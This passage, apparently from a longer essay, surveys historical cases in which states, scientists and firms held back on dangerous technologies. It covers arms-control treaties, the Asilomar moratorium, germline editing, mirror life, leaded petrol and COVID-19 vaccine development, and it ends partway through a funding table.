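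Each side's plan required the other side to take the early risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed where its uranium was while the United States still had its bombs. If the United States had then walked away, it would have lost little and learned a good deal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its main advantage before anyone had a reliable way to find a secret Soviet bomb project.

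Much of the argument was about the veto, but it probably mattered less. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war without the Security Council's permission, as Wallace and others pointed out at the time.

At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented them from taking effect.

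Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe once most of their troops had gone home. Most looked no more than about a decade ahead, and many were certain that the United States could stay in front for that long, so an arms race did not worry them much. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

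Historians differ over how much Baruch was to blame. OSTI's *International Control*, part of an official American history, presents his insistence on punishment as the only major change to the earlier plan, which had left punishment out so as not to suggest mistrust. Zaidi and Dafoe consider his version more hawkish in several respects, including the early survey. Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts more emphasis on Stalin's refusal to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty when he was close to having a bomb.

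Soviet documents show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He may have done so only to strengthen the Soviet position in the debate, since one of his delegation's scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. A gentler American plan would therefore probably have failed too, though Stalin would have found it harder to refuse.

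The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American intelligence officers had expected. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### The Washington Naval Treaty: limits that spies could check

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. Some were in service and others were still being built. The treaty of February 1922 followed his proposal closely. It also included France and Italy, and stopped most construction of new capital ships for ten years.

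| | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Naval officers regarded the battleship as the main measure of sea power, so the countries were giving up a weapon they valued. The United States gave up the most, since the ships it was building could have made its navy the strongest in the world. But Congress was reluctant to pay for them all, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. Each government saved a great deal of money and could expect its rivals to build less too.

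Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60. In return for the lower figure, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. This compensated Japan with security instead of money, by making it harder for the two countries to attack it.

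The treaty did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman think it didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build in a yard where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about any new one. The rivals would then have had time to respond before the ship was finished.

The same governments could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so effective limits would have required inspections. France insisted on them, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how small its stocks of war material were. The head of the Admiralty feared that "the bareness of the cupboard" would make France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

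The treaty capped the size of a cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at eight inches but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the powers were soon competing to build cruisers right up to the cap. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit, but a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers for the three largest navies. Italy and Japan built some cruisers that exceeded the permitted weight by more than a tenth. Spies could miss a violation of that size, but it did little to change the balance of naval power.

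Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower ratio, and the London treaty made them angrier. A nationalist shot Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who had accepted it, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended on the last day of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old maximum weight, behind screens. Spies could count battleships more accurately than they could measure them, and foreign navies underestimated the ship's size for years. But the treaty ended because Japan's leaders no longer wanted what it offered and left openly, not because of secret cheating.

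### The Biological Weapons Convention: a promise without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but they did not have to admit inspectors. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of itself.

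American tests at sea in the 1960s suggested that an aircraft spraying germs could infect people over a large area. Officials still saw little military need for biological weapons. Diseases act slowly, the wind can carry germs the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States gave up a weapon that worked but added little to its strength, hoping to keep others from acquiring it.

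The Soviet Union also joined the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Satellites were little help in finding it because a factory that grows bacteria for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon.

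In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak, but some prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Firm evidence about the wider Soviet biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

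With the payoffs of the two fleets, punishment delayed by 14 years, the time from 1975 to 1989, would deter only a government that discounted the future at about 5 per cent a year or less. Pasechnik's revelations did not bring swift punishment. Britain and the United States complained in private because they did not want to undermine Mikhail Gorbachev or endanger other negotiations.

The lack of inspections also hurt members that complied. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were also cheating until he visited their former weapons sites. The United States had given up its weapons, but it had no established way to prove this to its main rival.

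During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of US defences against germ warfare. Both objections arise because a biological weapons programme can be small and resemble legitimate research, so inspectors would have to look closely at many places that have good reasons for privacy.

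### INF and START: inspections that worked while they lasted

Satellites made the first limits on nuclear missiles possible. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but by 1972 the two superpowers could photograph each other's missile silos from space, and they agreed to limit the number of silos. Smaller missiles on trucks were harder to track because they could move at night. Both sides had good reason to value these missiles, since the Soviet SS-20 could hit any city in western Europe and the American Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes.

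In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, negotiators found a narrower solution in which American inspectors would watch a single Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

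Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but the treaty eliminated American missiles that could strike it with almost no warning. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successor covered missiles and bombers that could reach one superpower from the other.

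| | In force | Limit for each side | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew |
| START | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads; 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired |

Under START's counting rules, each superpower had more than 10,000 long-range warheads in 1990 and fewer than 6,000 by December 2001. Both valued these weapons highly, but neither needed so many. Giving up a few thousand of 10,000 warheads is far less risky than giving up all of them, as Baruch and Gromyko had tried to arrange.

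The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its terms provided. Some years later Russia began testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the United States believed could fly further than the treaty allowed. American intelligence discovered the missile without inspectors, and the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The United States withdrew only in August 2019, after Russia had deployed the missile. A cheat gains as much from a slow response as from slow detection, because n in the formula is the number of rounds before the punishment begins.

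Another reason for the United States to leave was that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its promise not to deploy such missiles first.

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the owner kept under covers to hide their design. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine. The State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but the United States could no longer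 send inspectors to count the warheads.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. On the day it expired, President Trump said he would prefer a new and better treaty to an extension. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did. An earlier gap lasted from December 2009 to February 2011, but the two governments were completing a successor treaty at the time.

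A promise of this kind can work if each side can see what the other does. Each country can still use satellites to count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. Inspectors used to check that number. Both countries have warheads in storage, and either could now load them onto missiles already in service without being seen.

### Do states give up only the weapons they don't need?

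A sceptic could say that governments ban only the weapons they have little use for. The United States renounced biological weapons but kept its nuclear weapons. States have also banned blinding lasers and weapons that alter the environment, but few armies had planned to rely on either. In an excerpt from *Army of None* in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre suggests that uncertainty about a new weapon's military value can make it easier to ban in advance.

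The history of the landmine treaty also supports the sceptic's view. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had joined, but in 2025 they announced that they would leave because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines to defend their borders.

Governments may also hope to gain an edge from an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have served several aims at once. Its example is the 1972 treaty on defences against ballistic missiles, whose American supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage. Signing a treaty is therefore not good evidence that a government expected to lose anything.

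The battleships of 1922 are the best counterexample. Aircraft sank several battleships in 1941, but in 1922 most admirals did not think the battleship was obsolete, and they fought hard over each ship. The INF missiles are almost as good an example, although both superpowers still had other nuclear weapons that could reach the same targets. In both cases a government gave up something it valued because its rival did too, and it could check that the rival had done so.

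Poison gas shows that restraint can hold without inspectors or any limit on stocks. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large supplies but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Scharre attributes this to fear of retaliation. Japan did use gas against China, which had none to retaliate with. Scharre also credits the simplicity of the rule, since "no gas" is unambiguous, whereas Britain and Germany failed to agree in practice on which bombing targets were civilian. It also helped that soldiers usually recognize a gas attack within minutes, while a stockpile can stay hidden for years.

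## Scientists and firms that held back without a treaty

A scientist who performs a forbidden experiment usually gains nothing until he publishes it. To get credit, he has to tell his rivals what he did, and journals, universities and funders can then deny him that credit. A country that cheats on an arms treaty, by contrast, gains by keeping quiet, so its rivals need satellites and inspectors to detect the cheating.

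Suppose a laboratory would gain 10 from publishing a forbidden result. If editors and funders punish it, the laboratory gains nothing from the result and loses grants worth 30. If the probability of punishment is q, the experiment's expected value is 10(1 − q) − 30q, or 10 − 40q, so the laboratory does at least as well by holding back when q is 0.25 or more. But editors and funders have much less power over anyone who can profit without publishing, such as a company with a product to sell.

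Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases in which private actors, with little government involvement, coordinated to reduce a technology's dangers. It found only six that seemed somewhat comparable to AI. Such efforts were more likely when the field was small, the danger was obvious, respected scientists and journals supported them, and the government seemed ready to step in otherwise.

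One of the six began in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its evidence in March anyway, and Szilard's circle in New York then released its own. Such secrecy is a weakest-link good, because a single publication informs everyone. American journals began withholding fission papers in 1940, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

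### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer genes among people, and urged Berg to stop. Berg saw little danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter, and Mertz gave up the experiment too. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis discovered a much easier way to join DNA. She used it to make the virus hybrids, but destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria.

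*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what Berg's group lost by holding back. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the new method on bacterial DNA, which seemed less dangerous than a tumour virus. By March 1973 they had copied the joined DNA in bacteria. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then helped them do the same with frog genes, and told Berg only afterwards. Berg was upset because his group had lost the chance to be first. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in the names of Cohen and Boyer, which eventually earned the two universities about $250 million. Holding back did not ruin Berg, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1980, but his rivals took much of the credit.

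The method was now simple enough for many laboratories to use. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, mainly those that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses. Cohen and Boyer signed it.

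*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone observed the moratorium, including scientists who disagreed with it. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding.

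Berg stopped in 1971 while others continued, so he fell behind. In the 1974 moratorium, all the competing laboratories stopped the same experiments at once, so none lost ground by complying, and each could expect to hear quickly if another resumed them. The moratorium also lasted only seven months, and Grace doubts that universal compliance with such a brief pause is much evidence of whether scientists would have given up a large part of their field.

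The rules were harder to keep once money was at stake. In 1977, UCSF scientists racing to clone the insulin gene broke them by using a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, built its insulin genes from chemicals, and the rules restricted such genes far less than genes taken from human cells. In 1978 it announced that its bacteria had made human insulin. A rival team from Harvard had to take its work with human DNA to a high-security laboratory in England. Grace reports that companies always followed the rules although nobody could force them to, and she attributes this to social pressure. But Genentech's success shows that a rule can also favour a competitor that finds a less restricted method.

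### Did Asilomar protect the public or the scientists?

Critics accuse the organisers of acting to keep control of their field. *Trust in Science*, a paper about later calls to ban the editing of human embryos, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg knew that Stanford had applied for a patent three months earlier, but most participants did not.

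If avoiding regulation was a goal, the scientists largely achieved it. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT, then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Elsewhere the scientists worked under rules they had helped write, which the NIH relaxed as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

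Restraint can be real even when the motive is selfish. The threat of a law worked much like a penalty, and it came soon enough to matter to people who wanted to continue their careers. A better criticism is that scientists were poor judges of their own work. Grace reports that Berg and two other leading participants all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but conceded that other people's might not be. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed. The feared organisms never appeared, so nobody knows whether the rules would have contained one.

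*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. Soviet weapons scientists later used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. They worked in secret for the state, so they had little to fear from a journal or an American funder.

### The Bermuda Principles: giving data to a rival every day

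The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort by laboratories in several countries to read all of human DNA. Scientists normally keep new data until they have published their own analysis, and American funders had allowed genome laboratories to keep theirs for six months. In February 1996 the leading laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to release long stretches of DNA sequence within a day, free for anyone to use. John Sulston in England and Robert Waterston in the United States, who had already been sharing data on a worm's DNA this way, pressed for the rule. The main British and American funders then required the laboratories they funded to follow it.

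In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and an instrument maker announced a company, later named Celera, that planned to sequence the human genome in three years, sell access to its database and patent some genes. Under the agreement, Celera could download the public laboratories' data every day and combine them with its own, but the public laboratories could not see Celera's data. They kept to the agreement anyway, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding to help them keep up. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

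The public scientists gave up their head start in analysing the data, and with it some chances to publish first. In return, releasing the data early made it harder for Celera or anyone else to patent the same DNA. They could release it mainly because their income came from funders who wanted the data to be free, whereas a company that depended on subscriptions could not have stayed in business if it had posted its results every night.

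Celera restricted part of its data for up to two years. The economist Heidi Williams found that the genes in that data attracted 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development than genes that had been public from the start. Celera stopped selling its database in 2005 and released the data.

### Editing the DNA of future children

If a doctor edits the DNA of an embryo, the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. The CRISPR technique made such editing cheap and fairly simple after 2012. In 2015 leading scientists called on others not to create children this way, and the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. Several of those involved, including Berg, had been at Asilomar. Some countries had laws against it, but elsewhere scientists were deterred mainly by the disapproval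 of their peers.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had the virus, but clinics already had a reliable way to keep it from infecting a child, so the twins gained little and faced unknown risks. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what He was planning. Some told him not to do it, but none warned the public.

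He had expected fame, but his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. The penalty came quickly once he revealed the births, as the theory of scientific credit predicts, but too late to protect the children. He had also misjudged q by assuming that his colleagues would admire him once the babies were born.

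The breach led to firmer rules. In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries proposed that governments halt all births of gene-edited children for a fixed period. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said that year that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime from 2021. By late 2025, nobody had publicly reported another birth of a gene-edited child.

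Companies may test this norm more than academics have. In 2025 a Californian start-up called Preventive revealed that it had raised about $30 million to study heritable editing, though it promised not to attempt a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. That May, three associations of scientists and firms in gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. Few people have had to give up much under the norm so far, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose one without it.

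### Mirror life: stopping before there is anything to stop

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria mostly recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

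Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reports that 38 prominent researchers warned of this danger in December 2024. They recommended that nobody create a mirror bacterium without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Some of them were giving up their own ambitions. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life, and some of the group had shared a $3 million American grant in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. After another meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal. Some of the signatories argued in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint was not enough and called for lasting policy.

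Giving up mirror bacteria is still a small sacrifice. Nobody has a product to withdraw, and few people have built a career on the work. The researchers estimated that scientists were at least a decade from being able to make a mirror bacterium, and Chemistry World reports that they considered its likely benefits "limited", since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

It is harder to decide how far short of a living mirror cell scientists should stop. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* describes a dispute over the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. It could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, wants research to stop well before the final step,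 because the world should still be safe if people break the rule slightly. But stopping earlier means giving up more useful work.

No group is known to be trying to create mirror life. But in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make it was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the parts. Proposals include a global moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell. The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is so great. He points out that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. Researchers can test parts of both claims without making a whole organism.

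### Leaded petrol: a century of looking away

Firms can make public promises too, as the vaccine makers did with their safety pledge in 2020. But they can also earn money without their peers' approval, as the makers of leaded petrol did for decades.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped it from igniting too early, which allowed more powerful engines. Leaded fuel went on sale in 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive.

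The companies knew that tetraethyl lead was poisonous. Health experts had warned them, and Midgley took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and more than 30 others fell ill. The companies had started selling the fuel without finding out how much harm its exhaust would do to the public.

Ethyl suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. After a study of about 250 men that lasted only months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban but urged further research. The government left most of that research to the industry. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, was the leading authority for about four decades and maintained that ordinary exposure to lead was harmless. The main funder was Ethyl, whose own product was under suspicion, whereas funders in the recombinant DNA case had used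 their money to make scientists careful.

General Motors' researchers had also tested alcohol, which prevents knocking. But alcohol had to make up a much larger share of the blend than lead did, it usually cost more, and the company could not control it with a patent. Midgley had praised alcohol as a fuel, yet he told a government conference in 1925 that lead was the only material available. Drivers in Britain could buy petrol blended with alcohol from the late 1920s until the 1960s, so the alternative was workable.

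Competition is a poor excuse for Ethyl's conduct. Its patents protected it from rival sellers of the additive in the United States until the 1940s, so it did not have to fear that another firm would take over the business. Individual refiners had a better excuse, because a refiner that gave up lead while its competitors kept using it would have had to charge more or sell a lower-octane fuel.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Americans carried far more lead than their ancestors had, and he lost research funding from the oil industry. In the 1970s American carmakers adopted catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust. Lead ruins a converter, so new cars needed unleaded fuel, about 50 years after the companies had passed over alcohol. Regulators also began to cut the lead in ordinary petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria,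 the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. Innospec, one of the last makers of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### Two attempts to count cases of restraint

These cases can't show how often people hold back, because famous examples aren't a representative sample. Two projects have searched more widely, both to learn whether anyone could slow AI development.

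The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He rated each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to AI, but he describes the ratings as subjective and says many of the cases need much more investigation. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from rational interests alone.

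Maas's list is deliberately broad. It includes radiological weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft. It also includes English sawmills, which investors avoided because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Some entries are doubtful. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further. He counts as abandoned Project West Ford, an American plan to put millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States launched the needles in 1963, and they worked, but communications satellites soon made them unnecessary.

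The research organisation AI Impacts used a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed studies.

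| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the climate artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the early experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition and political decisions, especially after accidents |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards and regulators |

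AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from them. Social norms were strongest when regulations backed them up. Regulators had reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Bans on using a technology also slowed its development, since builders improve and cut costs with practice. A few scientists could have great influence early on. For years climate researchers treated artificial cooling as taboo, but after a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

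The large sums in the table are mostly gains to society, and a government or firm that held back would have received only part of them if it had gone ahead. A drug company that finished its trials a month earlier would not have earned a trillion dollars. AI Impacts acknowledges that this is the biggest reason to doubt its cases, because by its own definition a technology belongs in the catalogue only if somebody could have captured the value.

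### The selection problem

Any such count can be too low because abandoned technologies leave few records. A company may never publish an idea it rejected, and historians mostly study inventions that succeeded. *Technologies in Decline*, a book about how societies give up technologies, calls this an "innovation bias". People may also decide later that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so overlook a real sacrifice.

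The count can also be too high, because dropping an unprofitable project can look like restraint. A firm that drops a failing product has an incentive to say it did so for the public good. Suppose companies dropped 1,000 projects, 100 out of concern for others and 900 because they expected to lose money. If a researcher recognises 80 per cent of the first group but mistakes 20 per cent of the second for restraint, the list will contain 80 real cases and 180 false ones, so only 31 per cent of it will be genuine. Finding more records would lengthen the list without improving that share. The researcher would need better evidence about each case, such as what the company expected to earn when it made the decision.

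Even a list without errors would not show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the tempting technologies that people went ahead with. A researcher could avoid this by choosing a whole class of technologies before looking at what happened to them. The closest example is nuclear weapons, where Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states pursued or considered, most of which they abandoned. But some of those states had an ally's protection and others gave in to an ally's pressure, so the count measures how often states stopped but not how much they gave up.

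## How COVID-19 vaccines were developed in under a year

The companies that developed COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 served the common interest mainly by working as fast as they could, whereas the fishing fleets and navies in the earlier cases would have served theirs by doing less. The most successful of the vaccine companies earned tens of billions of dollars.

### From genome to first dose

| Date | Event |
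|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genome of the new coronavirus |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 23 April | Oxford University and BioNTech begin testing their vaccines on people |
| 27 July | Moderna and the Pfizer–BioNTech partnership begin their large final trials |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine is more than 90 per cent effective |
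| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| 8 December | Margaret Keenan, aged 90, becomes the first person to receive it outside a trial |
| 11 and 18 December | The United States authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines |
| 30 December | Britain authorises the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine |

The first COVID-19 vaccine authorisation came 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. *Navigating the World that COVID-19 Made* (Bollyky, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2021) gives the previous record as four years, for the mumps vaccine, and the typical time for many vaccines as more than a decade. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because researchers had done much of the work on the COVID-19 vaccines before the virus appeared.

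### Where the time was saved

A vaccine exposes the immune system to part of a virus so that it can recognise the virus later. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make that part. A company can therefore design one from the virus's genome, without a sample of the virus.

Scientists already knew from research on two related diseases, SARS and MERS, that a vaccine should target the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and American researchers had found a way to hold it in its original shape, which provokes a better immune response. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been working with Moderna on an mRNA vaccine against MERS, and the two settled on the design of the new vaccine within two days of the genome's publication. Oxford had also tried a MERS vaccine, using a different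 method in which a modified cold virus carries the gene for the spike.

Luck played a part too. Researchers have tried and failed for about four decades to develop an HIV vaccine, and nobody could be sure in early 2020 that the new virus would be an easier target.

Testing took most of the remaining time. Vaccines normally go through three phases of human trials, growing from a small group of volunteers to tens of thousands. Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next. In 2020 regulators let them recruit for the later phases while the first was still finishing, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *What the world learned from the speedy development of the COVID vaccine*. This put more money at risk, since a bad early result would have wasted the preparations for a large trial, but companies still had to run the large trial. Regulators also reviewed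 data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. This "rolling review" cut their work from months to weeks.

The pandemic shortened the final trials because researchers can judge a vaccine only after enough participants have fallen ill, and widespread infection made that happen sooner. The final analysis of the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, which had about 43,000 participants, relied on 170 cases. Of these, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 were in the vaccinated group, which was about the same size. The vaccine therefore prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162).

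If 20,000 people receive a placebo and 0.4 per cent of them fall ill each month, a trial collects 160 cases from that group in two months. If only 0.04 per cent fall ill each month, collecting the same number takes 20 months. In 2015 a trial of two Ebola vaccines in Liberia could not show whether they worked, because the epidemic there ended before enough people had fallen ill.

Finally, companies started production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If they had waited for the results, they would have begun 2021 with an approved vaccine and hardly any doses. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that manufacturers made 6.4 billion doses in the ten months after the first authorisations. Manufacturers usually make 3.5 to 5.5 billion doses of all other vaccines combined in a year.

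### Who paid, and who profited

In May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up vaccines and treatments. It ordered or funded two vaccine candidates from each of three technologies, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole effort.

| Developer | Technology | Main US commitments by August 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | mRNA | $955 million for development; $1.5 billion for 100 million doses | US authorisation in December 2020 |
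| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Modified virus | Up to $1.2 billion, including 300 million doses | Widely used elsewhere, but never authorised in the US |
| Johnson & Johnson | Modified virus | $456 million for development; $1 billion for 100 million doses | US authorisation in February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, including 100 million doses | US authorisation in July 2022 |
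| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion, including 100 million doses | EU approval of a revised version in November 2022 |

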